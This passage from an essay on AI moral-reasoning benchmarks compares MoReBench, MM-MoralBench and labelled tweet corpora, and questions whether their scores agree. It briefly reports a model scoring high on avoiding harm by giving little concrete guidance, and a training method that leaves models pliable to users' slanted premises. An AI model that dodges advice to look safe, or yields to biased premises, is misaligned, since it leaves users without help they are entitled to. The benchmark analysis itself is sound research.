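That conclusion fits the figures for labels, but for explanations it depends on how overlap is calculated. When GPT-4o was prompted to reason step by step, its highlights in Portuguese had an overlap of 0.10 by the plain measure and 0.44 by the best match. Portuguese is the only language with two annotators, whose highlights overlapped by 0.55 to 0.63 after they discussed their disagreements. Llama's best-match score of 0.56 falls in that range, although using the best match inflates the model's score. Llama may often have found the relevant words but named the moral concern differently from the annotators. Yes-or-no labels don't show whether a model made that mistake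 or missed the moral content altogether.

### Graded reasoning

The most ambitious of these tests, *MoReBench* (2025), uses criteria written by experts to grade the reasoning behind a verdict instead of the verdict itself. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote marking guides for 1,000 dilemmas, with 23,018 criteria in all. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A guide for the council's decision might give +3 for considering the risk to children and −3 for advising officials to hide the test results.

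The researchers checked that the guides don't favour one side. Experts wrote strong essays for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the average scores of the two groups, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly.

The 14 models they graded did best at avoiding harmful advice and worst at weighing considerations against each other:

| What the criteria cover | Average share met | Lowest model | Highest model |
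|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying what matters | 53% | 32% | 69% |
| Reasoning clearly | 54% | 32% | 71% |
| Weighing considerations logically | 48% | 27% | 65% |
| Giving useful guidance | 50% | 27% | 71% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81% | 72% | 86% |

(The paper's text gives averages of 41.5% for logic and 77.5% for avoiding harm, figures that MINT Lab repeats, but the individual model scores average out to those in the table.)

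A model can avoid harmful advice by giving hardly any advice, so the gap between the last row and the others is less informative than it looks. Claude Opus 4.1 met 83% of the criteria on harm but only 32% of those on useful guidance, and the researchers found that it tended to offer detached analysis instead of concrete steps.

Length also affects the scores. The scores are based on the reasoning each model wrote before its final answer, and longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion. In several model families the smallest model scored highest, probably because its reasoning was longer. Companies such as OpenAI and Google often release only a summary of this reasoning, so Gemini's low scores may be partly due to short summaries. The language model gpt-oss-120b did the grading. It matched human graders fairly well, with an F1 of about 0.76, but it was also one of the 14 models tested.

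*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) shows another way a good score can mislead. It separates two properties that moral tests often treat as one. A model is consistent if its verdict stays the same when the options are reordered. Its judgment is valid, in the paper's sense, if it also holds up against a user's slanted premises and matches an accepted answer, such as the moral of a fable. According to the subtitle, training a model to reward its own moral arguments makes it "decisive but pliable". Someone who tested only for consistency could mistake that for better judgment.

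### Do the scores go together?

Comparing which models score highest on each test is more useful than comparing average scores, which may differ only because one test is harder. No published study appears to have run the same models on both labelled online text and another kind of moral test and reported the correlation between their scores.

The closest test is *MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which expanded the vignettes into 1,160 illustrated scenes with speech bubbles and gave 27 models three tasks. The models judged whether the behaviour was wrong, named the foundation it violated, and chose what they would say in the character's place. The researchers report that models were not very consistent across tasks, but they don't give correlations. Their published scores imply a correlation of about 0.75 between naming the foundation and judging the act, and about 0.58 between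 naming the foundation and choosing what to say.

| Model | Judging the act | Naming the foundation | Choosing what to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 68% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 60% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 74% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73% | 69% | 60% |
| Guessing | 50% | 14% | 50% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was second best of the 27 models at naming foundations, but it chose the acceptable line only 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. So the ability to name a moral concern seems to be loosely correlated with other moral abilities. Even that correlation may have another cause, since a model that can't make out the picture will do badly on all three tasks. The scenes are also much more clear-cut than tweets, because each one illustrates a single violation that the researchers chose in advance.

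In the same paper, Yan and colleagues ran ten of the models on MoralBench, which other researchers had built from the moral foundations questionnaire and vignettes. More worryingly, scores on the two tests have a correlation of about −0.78, even though the tests share a theory and some of their source material. GPT-5 came first of the ten on the picture test and second to last on MoralBench. The MoralBench scores all lie between 48.6 and 53.6, so the order depends on small differences. Replacing the pictures with text descriptions weakens the negative correlation to about −0.59.

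*MoReBench* provides little evidence on whether moral tests agree with each other, because it compares its scores with tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and user preference, not with other moral tests. It reports correlations between −0.25 and 0.22 and concludes that those tests can't predict moral reasoning. With 14 models, however, a correlation must reach about 0.53 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so the study could have missed a moderate link. Scores for a model's reasoning and for its final answer correlated at only 0.21, or 0.47 after a correction for length. Because scores for two parts of the same response agree this loosely under the same marking guide, we can't assume that labelling scores agree with reasoning scores.

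Psychologists would want two things from a new test before trusting it. Its scores should go with those of other tests of the same ability, and they should go with them more closely than with tests of different abilities. The second condition matters here because stronger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Suppose labelling and moral reasoning have a correlation of 0.6, and each has a correlation of 0.75 with an ordinary reading test. A partial correlation estimates how much of the link remains among models that read equally well:

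r = (0.6 − 0.75 × 0.75) / (1 − 0.75²) ≈ 0.09

Almost nothing remains in this case, so the labelling test would mostly measure reading ability. A fairly cheap study could settle the matter by giving 30 or more models the Reddit comments, the Moral Dilemma Dataset, a set of graded dilemmas and a reading test with no moral content. Until someone runs this study, the claim that labelling scores measure a general moral ability has no direct support from other tests.

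### What labelled text does better, and worse

People wrote the tweets and Reddit comments in the labelled corpora for their own purposes. The other tests rely much more on staged material, such as vignettes that each illustrate one foundation, dilemmas rewritten by a model, and scenarios that a model extended to make them harder. Clausen and colleagues also found that most datasets for testing moral judgment build on earlier ones, mainly three collections based on Reddit posts and crowdsourcing, so an error in one of those collections can spread to many tests. The labelled corpora are largely separate from these datasets and therefore provide a more independent check.

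They are also far larger, with about 51,000 tweets and Reddit comments in total. Several people labeled each text, more than in *MFTCXplain* and more than the one author and one reviewer who worked on each guide in *MoReBench*. The Moral Dilemma Dataset has even more, with about 32 verdicts per case.

Annotators also don't have to agree on who is right. Once the answer key exists, a simple program can score the answers, so the result doesn't depend on how well another language model grades essays.

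A moral foundations label doesn't show whether a model weighs a brother's hopes sensibly against two children's security, whether it would keep its view if a user disagreed, or which words led to its answer. Researchers also can't change one fact in an old tweet and know how the annotators would have labelled the new version. Kilov and colleagues' stories with irrelevant details test something closer to moral attention, though there are far fewer of them than labelled posts.
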